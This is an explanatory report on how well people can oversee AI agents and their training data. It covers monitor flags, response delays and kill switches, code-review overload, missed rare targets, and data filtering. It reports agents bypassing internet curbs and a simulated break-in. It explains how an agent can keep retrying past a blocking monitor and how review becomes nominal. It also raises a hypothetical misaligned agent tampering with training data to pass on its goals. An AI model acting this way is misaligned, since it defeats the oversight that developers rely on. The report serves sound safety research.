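Anthropic avoids an endless backlog because people there don't try to read most of the flags. AI systems handle those, which keeps waits short but makes oversight depend on how well the flags are ranked. A team can also reorder its queue to put the worst cases first, which helps if someone can identify them before reading them.

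Sudden bursts of flags strain review capacity more than steady growth does. Pistillo and colleagues imagine a burst of 5,000 flags, which would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 a week if no other work arrived. If ordinary cases still took up 40 of the 50 weekly reviews, clearing the burst would take 500 weeks, or nearly ten years.

They concede that staff could speed up in an emergency, but think it unclear whether this would be enough in a severe incident. At 20 minutes each, 5,000 flags would take 42 people a week to read, or 208 people one eight-hour day. A company could find that many people only if it had already trained them and they could leave their other work.

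Reviewers can also stop an incident without reading 5,000 flags. If the flags come from the same run and describe the same behaviour, the first few should be enough to justify a pause. Reviewers need to read the rest to find out what the agents did and whom they harmed, which can take a long time, as OpenAI found in September 2026 when investigating its agents' past use of the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked". He said staff were working through "petabytes of agent activity logs" in order of severity, and that OpenAI was adding resources.

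A petabyte is a million billion bytes. One person reading at Brysbaert's average speed would need 5.8 million working years to read that much plain English text, at about six bytes a word. Most of a log is machine-generated detail that nobody would read word by word, and software can quickly search it for known signs of trouble. Even so, this volume is why people outside the company were still waiting to learn what had happened.

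### From an action to its end

Even when a monitor catches a bad action, the agent could do damage for hours before anyone stops it. Pistillo and colleagues divide this time into three delays: from the action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a remedy. They call the total a window of "temporary, unintentional Handoff" because the agent controls its own work until somebody intervenes.

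The first delay depends on how often the monitor runs. OpenAI has an AI reviewer check its frontier RL runs and internal coding agents at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. A turn can be long, and NDTV Profit reports that the company is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. If problems arise at random moments, checks 30 minutes apart would add an average delay of 15 minutes before each review begins.

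The second delay depends on whether a person is on call. Anthropic's reviews usually happen within a week, which is fast enough to learn how models behave but much too slow to stop anything. OpenAI's system pages staff for serious alerts.

The third is easy to overlook because it begins when a person is already reading and the problem seems to be under control. It was by far the longest in OpenAI's incident of September 20, 2026, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot.

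News reports of the response differ slightly. Business Today gives the first two times, a flag within 15 minutes and a human reader three minutes later, and adds that the team could investigate while the run was still under way. That makes the response sound like an 18-minute success, because the article leaves out how long the run continued. Business Standard reports that staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* has the same sequence in its text but counts the two and a half hours from the alert in its introduction. The choice of starting point changes the total by three minutes. Taking the later one, the response went as follows:

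| Delay | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Action to flag | up to 15 minutes |
| Flag to review | 3 minutes |
| Review to stop | about 150 minutes |
| Total | about 168 minutes |

Almost 90 percent of the time passed after a person had started reviewing the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports OpenAI's explanation that an automatic stop had failed, which left people unsure whether to end the run. More reviewers would hardly have helped, since a reviewer had the alert within minutes. The company lacked a working automatic stop and a clear understanding of who should act when it failed.

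OpenAI already had rules for this, which it announced in August. They require an alert within 30 minutes and, in serious cases, a pause unless staff can rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. CyberScoop reported at the time that unresolved problems would pause the work automatically. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the rules cover all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it monitors.

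The September run probably fell under those rules. If so, the alert met the first deadline with 15 minutes to spare. The second deadline would have expired about 48 minutes after the action, and the run continued for another two hours. The company described the incident as much less severe than some earlier ones but still followed it with an 11-day pause, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

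In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central stop switch for research jobs. Every job must register and receive an identifier, which the software that runs the model checks before producing any output. Once someone orders a stop, the software refuses further requests from the job, so the job's own code may keep running but can't get anything more from the model. OpenAI says it built the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to halt model output if Control Room itself goes down.

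According to NDTV, the 35 seconds is the longest it can take for a job to stop making progress after Control Room receives the instruction. The delay exists because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds does not include the time needed to see a problem and decide what to do about it. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results, or figures on how often it has used the switch and how many of those stops were false alarms.

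With Control Room, an immediate order from the September reviewer could have ended the run about 19 minutes after the action. If she had still been unsure whether to stop it, the run could have lasted as long as it did. To address such indecision, OpenAI has the monitoring system issue the stop order automatically in sufficiently serious cases, according to Diario TI. This avoids the delay of waiting for a human decision, but it is practical only for the rare alerts that are very likely to be right. In the earlier example, a company that automatically stopped every flagged session would interrupt more than 1,600 harmless sessions for each bad one.

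The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run averaged about 41 tokens a second each. At that rate, one agent would write about 1,400 tokens in 35 seconds, or roughly two pages of text. In 168 minutes it would write about 413,000 tokens, which would take a person nearly 22 hours to read.

How much delay is tolerable depends on how quickly harm follows. In OpenAI's reconstruction of the July attack, more than 30 hours passed between the simulated alert and the break-in at Hugging Face. A response as slow as September's would have stopped the agents a day before the break-in, but a review a few days later would have been too late to prevent it. An agent that already has access to a live database would not leave that much time to respond.

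Monitors that block an action before it takes effect remove the first delay, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that they generally block only single actions, so the agent can keep searching for a way around them. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor stops 99 percent of harmful attempts and that attempts are independent. After 69 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 50 percent. An agent can make 69 attempts very quickly, so a person or an automatic rule still has to end the session if the agent keeps trying.

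### The cost of waiting for people

Companies have a strong economic reason to shorten human review, and it gets stronger as their models improve. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967 about computers that divide a task among several processors. If a share f of the original time can't be made any faster, and the rest becomes s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

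Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, including 20 spent waiting for people to review and approve things. If AI does the other 80 hours of work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours, a speed-up of 3.6. If AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 20 hours. So when 20 percent of a process's time is spent waiting for people, speeding up the rest can make the whole process at most five times as fast.

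Pistillo and colleagues use the law to explain why handing over review becomes more tempting with time. In the original 100-hour project, halving review time saves 10 hours, or 10 percent. Once the AI is ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours, and the same 10 hours are 36 percent of it. Doubling the AI's speed again would save only 4 hours, so a company in a hurry gains more from halving review time.

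They support this with the Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time "idly waiting for human input". This doesn't show that work at Anthropic could go five times as fast without people, because the figure describes sessions, and a session can wait while the project goes on. An engineer might have ten sessions open, with two running and eight waiting at any moment. Each session would then be idle 80 percent of the time on average, although agents were working for her all day. "Human input" could also mean an answer to a question or a new task, so only part of the waiting may involve review. To apply Amdahl's law, we would need to know what share of a project's total duration is spent with all work stopped until a person reviews something. The 80 percent is better evidence that human attention is scarce relative to the number of agents available.

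People can end up doing less of the review even if a company doesn't formally drop any checks. Pistillo and colleagues think the volume and speed of AI output push reviewers to approve work faster than they can judge it or to leave more decisions to other AI agents. They expect long review times to have a similar effect in emergencies, since a company that can't respond fast enough may let agents end jobs or withdraw access on their own. They suggest that companies report flags resolved by agents separately from those handled by people, because otherwise response times would seem to improve while people did less of the work.

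Amdahl's law applies only to review that the work has to wait for. If agents keep working while people read yesterday's transcripts, the company pays the reviewers' salaries but the work isn't delayed, so it has little reason to speed up the reading. The commercial pressure is therefore greatest on review that must approve an action before it takes effect. An agent needs this kind of review when nothing isolates it from live systems.

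## How accurate are people when there is too much to review?

The best available evidence of what reviewers do when their workload grows comes from software companies. When an engineer proposes a change to shared code, called a pull request, a colleague normally reads it before the engineer merges it. The company keeps a record of who looked at each change and whether anyone commented. These records show how much people read and how closely, but not how many faults they catch. Experiments in which people search images for rare targets do measure how many they catch, but nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on people who read AI transcripts.

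### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90 percent of them as written by AI, and the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

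Total volume rose 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers. The number of people reviewing rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to deal with. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
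| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests with a human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, but because total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, about 1.7 times as many pull requests received one. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per reviewer stayed about the same. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer's commented reviews held at around three a month. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent, which is about nine times as many pull requests at the higher volume.

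When people did engage with AI-written code, they scrutinized it. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. They found that AI-written ones drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merge, but they found no difference in the number of review rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code.

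The company didn't get faster at careful review. Before the increase, nine tenths of the pull requests that received a human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall times fell because more pull requests were finished without a human comment.

### What a flat revert rate leaves out

If reviewers were letting more bad code through, engineers might have to undo more of it afterwards. The researchers therefore counted reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, and found that the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. They also checked whether engineers soon had to open a bug fix in the same repository after an AI-written change. Engineers did so more often than after their other changes, but they also opened more new features. After a week, the increases in bug fixes and new features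 differed by only 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

This is decent evidence against a sudden surge in broken code, but weak evidence about whether review stayed as good. An engineer reverts a change only after noticing a fault and deciding to undo the whole change instead of patching it. A security hole or a confusing design can sit in the code for years before that happens. A change that weakens a test may never be reverted, because it makes fewer things appear to fail. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

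It is also possible that human comments at this company never prevented many reverts, or that the AI reviewers caught the same faults. Either would be good news for the company, but the data can't tell these explanations apart from the possibility that everyone is noticing fewer faults.

Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports much worse results in its *AI Engineering Report 2026*. The report uses two years of data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams, and compares the two quarters when each team used AI least with the two when it used AI most. In the quarters with the most AI use, the median time in review was 5.4 times as long and the median wait for a first review was 2.6 times as long. There were also 3.4 times as many incidents per pull request, meaning failures in live systems.

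Faros also reports that 31.3 percent more pull requests were merged without review by a person or an AI agent. Faros gives no starting share, so this relative increase could mean a rise from 3 to 4 percent of merges or from 30 to 39 percent. If the figure instead refers to the number of unreviewed merges, much of the increase comes from developers merging more pull requests overall, because merges per developer rose by 16.2 percent. The unreviewed share would then have risen by only about 13 percent in relative terms.

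The incident figures are hard to reconcile. Faros says monthly incidents rose by 57.9 percent, while incidents per pull request more than tripled. Both could be true of the same teams only if the number of pull requests fell by more than half, but merges rose. Different companies probably supplied different measures. Faros also published only statistically significant correlations, which leaves out anything that didn't change. Its finding that review got slower is believable because He and colleagues saw the same thing, but its exact multiples deserve little weight.

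*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular public code repositories and found no recorded review for 61 percent of them. Agents wrote 72 percent of the review comments on the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI closed without explicit review. But maintainers can read a change without leaving a record, so these figures overstate how much code nobody read.

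Bodkin and colleagues studied 224 organisations with open AI projects. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI use, the same rate as before coding agents existed. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The exception was a group of highly automated contributors the researchers call "fleet operators". People reviewed less than 30 percent of this group's pull requests, down from about 50 percent in early 2024. The decline therefore seems to come largely from a few very prolific contributors whose work already got less review than other people's.

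### Does overloaded review become nominal?

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives an argument for why this kind of decline should be expected. Let V be the number of items that need review in a period, L the time that one item takes to review properly, and C the reviewers' total time. Proper review of everything is possible only if:

V × L ≤ C

If 100 items need half an hour each, they need 50 hours. With only 40 hours, reviewers must either leave 20 items unread or cut the time for each to 24 minutes. Naito argues that review becomes nominal, a formality that no longer involves real scrutiny, if the shortage persists and three premises hold:

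- People or organisations remain accountable for errors, so they have to keep approving items and can't blame the AI system.
- Review capacity has a limit and grows slowly.
- Anyone can submit material, and AI makes it cheap to produce, so nothing ties the amount submitted to what reviewers can handle.

Naito credits this argument to earlier work and takes the premises as given. He calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis. His main examples are patent offices, courts and academic journals.

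The best evidence that less time makes review less accurate comes from patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. A study that Naito cites found that after promotion they search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. Unlike the code data, the study compares reviewers' decisions with a later judgement of whether they were right.

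Naito also shows why hiring gives only temporary relief. If volume grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity delays overload by the time volume takes to double. At 30 percent growth a year, that is 2.6 years. If Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer took two years, the volume doubled every eight months, so doubling the number of reviewers would have delayed overload by eight months.

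The company that He and colleagues studied fits some of these premises better than others. Volume per reviewer doubled, and reviewers responded by approving more without comment, as we would expect from the argument. But three commented reviews a month is far below the limit of human attention. The reviewers were also writing code, and management had set a target for writing code but none for reviewing it. The effort they gave to careful review stayed fixed, and a company can change that much faster than it can train new experts.

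The third premise clearly fails, because only employees and the company's own tools could submit code, and the company had asked for twice as much of it. Naito excludes cases where an institution controls its own volume, since it may then keep up. This company didn't keep up, which suggests that a management target can overload reviewers as much as submissions from strangers can. AI developers are in the same position because they choose how many agents to run.

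Accountability also loosened late in the study, when the company began to let some pull requests through with AI review and automatic approval. This may be more honest than having a person click "approve" without reading the code, since everyone can see that no human judged it.

Review therefore became nominal for some of the code, but people commented on more pull requests than ever, and the wait for those reviews suggests that they took time over them. Whether commenting on a fifth of the changes is enough depends on which changes those were. If they included nearly all the risky ones, the company may have lost little. He et al. don't report whether they did, but recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review.

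Naito's model also shows how a revert rate could stay flat while quality fell. If p is the share of items with a fault and d is the share of faults that someone notices, then:

noticed faults = V × p × d

unnoticed faults = V × p × (1 − d)

Suppose 4 percent of 1,000 changes are faulty and engineers notice half of the faults. They revert 20 changes, or 2 percent, and miss 20. Now suppose volume rises to 3,100 changes, 5 percent are faulty, and engineers notice only 40 percent of the faults. They revert 62 changes, which is still 2 percent, but miss 93. These rates are invented, and the data from He and colleagues neither confirm nor rule out a pattern like this.

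### Why people miss rare targets

Even reviewers with enough time can miss a problem because they hardly ever see one. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported an experiment modelled on airport baggage screening. People looked for a target among other objects and said whether it was there. They missed about 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30 percent when only 1 percent of images did, even though the targets were no harder to see.

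Later experiments found similar results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets when targets appear in 10 percent of images or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for trained radiologists and US airport screeners.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. They used signal detection theory to separate sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before saying "yes". A simple miss rate mixes the two. Rarity had no clear effect on sensitivity, but it shifted the criterion towards saying "no" by 1.8 standard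 deviations, which is a very large effect.

A worked example shows how much damage this can do. Imagine a reviewer who at first catches 89 percent of real problems and raises a false alarm on 11 percent of harmless items. If she becomes more reluctant to say "yes" without getting any worse at telling the two apart, she might catch 60 percent and raise a false alarm on only 1.4 percent. Suppose she reviews 10,000 items, of which 100 are real problems:

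| | Cautious about saying "no" | Reluctant to say "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems missed | 11 | 40 |
| False alarms | 1,089 | 139 |
| Total errors | 1,100 | 179 |

The reviewer who is reluctant to flag problems makes far fewer mistakes overall, so becoming more reluctant when problems are rare is sensible if all mistakes do equal harm. It stops being sensible when a miss does more than about 33 times as much harm as a false alarm. This is often true in safety review, where a false alarm may take an hour of somebody's time and a miss could let an agent break into another company.

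The true shift may be smaller than 1.8 standard deviations. Caruso and colleagues found the largest shifts in the smallest studies, which can happen when researchers publish mainly striking results. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the publications didn't report enough data.

Some misses are accidental. People who say "no" hundreds of times in a row start to answer before they have finished looking, and they catch some of these mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last answer. People also miss targets because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and they attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering.

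### From images to transcripts

Reading a transcript differs from searching an X-ray, and some of the differences make the effect of rarity larger while others make it smaller.

How often reviewers see a real problem depends on what the monitor sends them. In the earlier example with randomly chosen flags, 0.06 percent were real. Most experiments used rates between 2 and 5 percent, and the effect grew as targets became rarer, so reviewers could do worse at 0.06 percent than in those experiments. If a ranking raised the rate to one real flag in ten, reviewers would probably be more willing to recognise a problem. A good ranking could therefore raise two factors in the detection product: the chance that a real case reaches a person and the chance that the person notices it.

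However, even if real problems were common among the flags, some kinds would still be rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches by players of an airport-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players had to look for 78 illegal items. Their detection rate was 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent for items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A transcript reviewer who sees reward hacking every week might get very good at recognising it and still miss an agent that quietly copies a password.

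Transcript reviewers rarely find out about their misses, which may help them. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift when experimenters told people after every answer whether it was right, probably because this kept reminding them how rare the targets were. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and they start to count milder cases as examples of the rare category. Deciding whether an agent's action was misconduct or just clumsy seems more like sorting than searching, so reviewers might drift towards calling trivial things serious. They would then waste time but miss fewer problems. Transcript reviewers therefore may not miss four times as much as they would if problems were common.

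People can also become less accurate when they watch for a long time. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that such experiments use brief signals, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A stored transcript also stays available, so a tired reader can take a break and go back to it. Mackworth's result applies more directly to someone who watches several agents live and has to notice a bad command as it scrolls past.

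Reviewers also can't take in a transcript at a glance. They may have to remember what the agent promised an hour earlier or work out why it opened a particular file. Image experiments barely test this kind of reasoning. Fatigue and lack of time could therefore make transcript reviewers worse at telling good behaviour from bad, as well as more reluctant to say "yes".

### Approving what a machine proposes

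Reviewers of AI work usually start from something a machine has already judged acceptable, such as a finished change or a summary describing a session as harmless. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less checking than it needs. Fluent text makes the bias worse because people tend to believe what is easy to read. Naito notes that giving people explanations has often failed to reduce it. But he also cites experiments in which people rated the same text as less accurate when it was labeled as AI-written.

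A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are rubber-stamping, or approving requests without judging them. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approve 93 percent of the permission requests they see, but most requests are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. The AI reviewer in OpenAI's Codex snapshot, which does not get tired, approved 99 percent.

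The approval rate can't show whether people refuse the few requests they should refuse, which is what matters. If 1 percent of requests are dangerous, someone who approves everything has an approval rate of 100 percent, and someone who refuses only the dangerous ones has a rate of 99 percent. The silent approvals in He and colleagues' data are ambiguous in the same way. Some of those reviewers read the code closely and had nothing to add, while others probably just clicked approve. Recording how long each person had the change open would help, but someone can look at code for ten minutes without understanding it.

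Reviewers can also wrongly dismiss a monitor's alarm, because after seeing hundreds of false alarms they learn to expect another. No public account shows whether this influenced OpenAI's on-call staff when they let the evaluation continue after the June 2026 warning, but the experiments on rare targets suggest that the risk is real.

AI review tools don't clearly relieve the pressure of having too much to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that they remove reviewers' difficulties with volume.

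### Planting problems to test the reviewers

Airports have used seeded-flaw tests for decades. Software adds fictitious weapons to the X-ray images of real passengers' bags, and screeners press a button when they see a threat. The software then tells them whether it was fictitious. The tests give the airport a running estimate of each screener's recall, and screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would.

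In covert tests, people carry mock weapons through the checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a 95 percent miss rate for baggage screeners, which seems to come from these tests. The testers had to get past the whole checkpoint, so the rate doesn't only measure how well people read X-rays. In one case staff stopped a tester after an alarm and then failed to find a fake explosive during the pat-down.

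Such tests work only if staff don't know about them. In 2006, an internal message at the US Transportation Security Administration warned airports about covert tests and described how some of the testers were operating. Staff search more carefully when they suspect a test, so a leaked test measures how well they can perform when they try, which is often much better than how they usually perform.

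Planted cases can improve performance as well as measure it, but the benefit is limited. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that, in experiments with letters, people missed fewer rare targets when researchers planted known targets and gave feedback on them. The benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind was planted, and it carried over poorly to other kinds. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases was no better than having two people read each image.

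AI developers don't appear to have published a comparable test of the people who read their monitors' alerts. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step. The seeded-flaw test that Pistillo and colleagues propose would cover that step together with the monitors. Naito suggests that a review team first use its existing records to find the workload at which errors start to rise, and keep safely below it. The team would then plant errors from time to time to check whether accuracy had slipped.

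A test of this kind wouldn't need many cases. If reviewers catch about 80 percent of planted problems, planting 62 is enough to estimate the true figure to within about 10 percentage points. At Anthropic's rate of 50 transcripts a week, planting two a week would take 31 weeks. Planting ten a week would take just over six, but a fifth of the transcripts people read would then be fake. Reviewers would soon expect problems and look harder for them, so measured recall would be higher than in a normal week. The slower test gives a more realistic estimate, but the company may have replaced the model before the test ends.

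The result would also apply only to the kinds of problem that the testers planted. Monitors would have to treat the fake transcripts, and AI summaries would have to describe them, just like real ones. Otherwise reviewers could learn to recognise the fakes, as an airport screener might learn that the fictitious guns have unusually sharp edges.

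## Can people review the data on which models are trained?

Overlooking a bad transcript means missing one session, but overlooking a bad piece of training data may leave the model with a fault that turns up in millions. People could read some kinds of training data in full, but almost none of other kinds.

### Pre-training text

Strangers wrote most of the pre-training corpus, and automated crawlers collected it from the web. Reading a corpus the size of Llama 3's would take hundreds of thousands of person-years, so developers have people judge a small sample and use software to extend their judgement to the rest. The usual method has four steps:

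1. People label some documents as wanted or unwanted.
2. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, learns from those labels.
3. The classifier scores every document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold.
4. People read samples of what the classifier removed and kept, then adjust the threshold or add labels.

A low threshold removes more harmless text, and a high one leaves more harmful text in.

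O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a version of this method to keep a model ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They started with 24,453 scientific papers on such biology, which experts had selected for an earlier project, and 66,360 papers on general biology. Their main corpus had about 410 million web documents.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the weapons-related papers, which gave a list of 6,178 keywords. Software then searched the corpus and found at least two of these keywords in about 8.4 percent of the documents, or 34.5 million. One version of the filter removed all of these documents. Another passed them to a classifier, which used their full text and removed only those that seemed relevant.

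Experts had chosen the papers, but Llama labelled all of the roughly 75,000 web pages that the classifier learned from. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and gave them multiple-choice questions. In one test, the models saw all four answers together. In another, they judged each answer separately, which makes it harder to guess by comparing answers. Random guessing would score 25 percent on either test.

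| Filter | Weapons-related biology, answers shown together | Weapons-related biology, answers judged separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Keywords only | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Keywords, then classifier | 35% | 26% | 57% |

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test and lost little or no general knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore the missing biology by training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the filtered models were much more resistant to relearning it than models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training.

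### How many mistakes did the filter make?

In tests, the keyword list caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, and 44 to 58 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant. That second share was probably lower in the real corpus. When O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier to remove only documents it scored as more likely relevant than not, the share of documents removed fell from 8.4 to 0.94 percent. If that setting is about right, only one in nine flagged documents was relevant.

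The recall figure is less reassuring than it looks because the test papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the keywords, and the test web pages were all ones the keyword list had already flagged. The list could not miss any of those pages, so the test doesn't estimate how many relevant pages were among the 375 million that the list did not flag. As with monitors and transcripts, someone would have to read a sample of the unflagged pages to find out.

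Even at 98 percent recall, about 79,000 relevant documents would remain in the corpus, assuming the 0.94 percent were all relevant. That was evidently too few to teach much to a model of this size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) raises the possibility that much larger models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a handful that a user supplies later.

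That study removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a long article can lose one dangerous passage and keep the rest. It reports that this gives a better trade-off than document filtering, that the trade-off improves as models grow, and that the labels needn't be perfect. But its classifier recognises text about a subject, while the developer wants to remove whatever makes the model capable of doing harm. A reviewer who checks whether a passage is about virology would miss that difference.

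Filtering takes much less computation than training. O'Brien and colleagues put the extra computation at 0.83 percent of a training run. The share is larger when measured in processor time, at roughly 18 percent, because filtering took 2,880 processor-hours (a day and a half on 80 processors) and training took about 15,600. Some of the filtering time may have gone on keyword searches that barely used those processors. Expert judgement was also expensive. The project that produced the labelled papers, along with similar material on other dangers, had spent over $200,000, while the computing contract for all the study's pre-training runs came to $476,000. A developer worried about a different danger would need new experts and new labels.

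Filtering may not work at all for some dangers. Earlier researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. If they are right, removing stories about liars from the corpus would not stop a model from deceiving its users. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering the corpus does little to stop an agent from using dangerous information it looks up later.

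They also noted in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pre-training data. None had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it had tested the result.

### An audit that came too late

Illegal images can remain in a training corpus after automated filtering, as they did in LAION-5B, a public collection released in 2022. It held links to 5.85 billion captioned images, and its makers had used a classifier to mark those that were probably unsafe. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* finding 3,226 entries suspected to be child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. By then developers had trained widely used image generators on parts of the collection. LAION withdrew the collection and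 released a cleaned version in 2024.

The suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million, so a person looking at random images would have had to see more than 5 million for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Thiel instead used the collection's own safety scores to pick out likely candidates and compared them with databases of known abuse images, so nobody had to look at the material. Human review would have been unsuitable for this search even with enough people, because viewing the material would have been distressing and in many places illegal.

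### Human-written examples and preference labels

After pre-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and teach it which of two answers people prefer. Paid contractors traditionally wrote the examples and made the comparisons. This data is small enough for people to review. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project used about 40 contractors and tens of thousands of prompts. Meta reported in 2023 that Llama 2 had used 27,540 written examples and more than 1.4 million comparisons. Assuming ten minutes per example and two per comparison, a team of 26 working full time could check all these examples and comparisons in about a year.

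It's hard to decide what counts as an error in training data. The contractors who compared model outputs for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. A second reader who disagrees with a quarter of the labels may have found mistakes or may just have different taste. Reviewers can catch an answer that is false or breaks a written rule, but they can't settle which of two decent answers is better by rereading them.

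Some faults in training data show up only across thousands of labels. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed a set of human comparisons and found that people tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user's stated views. Together, these choices teach a model to flatter, but each one could seem reasonable to a reviewer, so it took a statistical analysis to find the pattern.

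Developers also cannot be sure that people wrote the data that is supposed to be human-written. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 percent of crowd workers used a language model for a summarising task.

### Data that models write

Developers now have models write a good deal of training text, including textbook-style explanations, practice problems and rewritten web pages. Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model from 2024, trained on about 400 billion tokens of such text in 50 broad types. Reading all of it would take more than 10,000 person-years. But someone can spend a few days reading the 50 sets of instructions that produced it, and then read a sample of each type. Model-written data is easier to review than the web in this respect, because it is generated from instructions, and a mistake in the instructions tends to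 recur throughout the output.

Training data can fail to have its intended effect even when the recipe is sensible and the samples are accurate. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers on dangerous biology with false information, hoping that training on them would make a model even more ignorant of the subject. One set had subtle errors, while the other had blatant ones and repeatedly mentioned high-school cell biology. Adding these documents to the training mix brought no clear improvement over filtering alone, and further training on them often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics. The researchers suspect that the false papers still familiarised the models with the subject, which helped them guess answers. A reviewer could have confirmed that the papers were wrong, as intended, without foreseeing these results.

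A reviewer also learns little from the recipe if the model that carries it out can't be trusted. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from its developer's, could tamper with pre-training text, later training data or preference comparisons so that its successor shares its goals. The successor would then help build the next model, in what they call a "misalignment cycle". The scenario is hypothetical, but agents already generate and filter some of this data.

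### How much does careful review miss?

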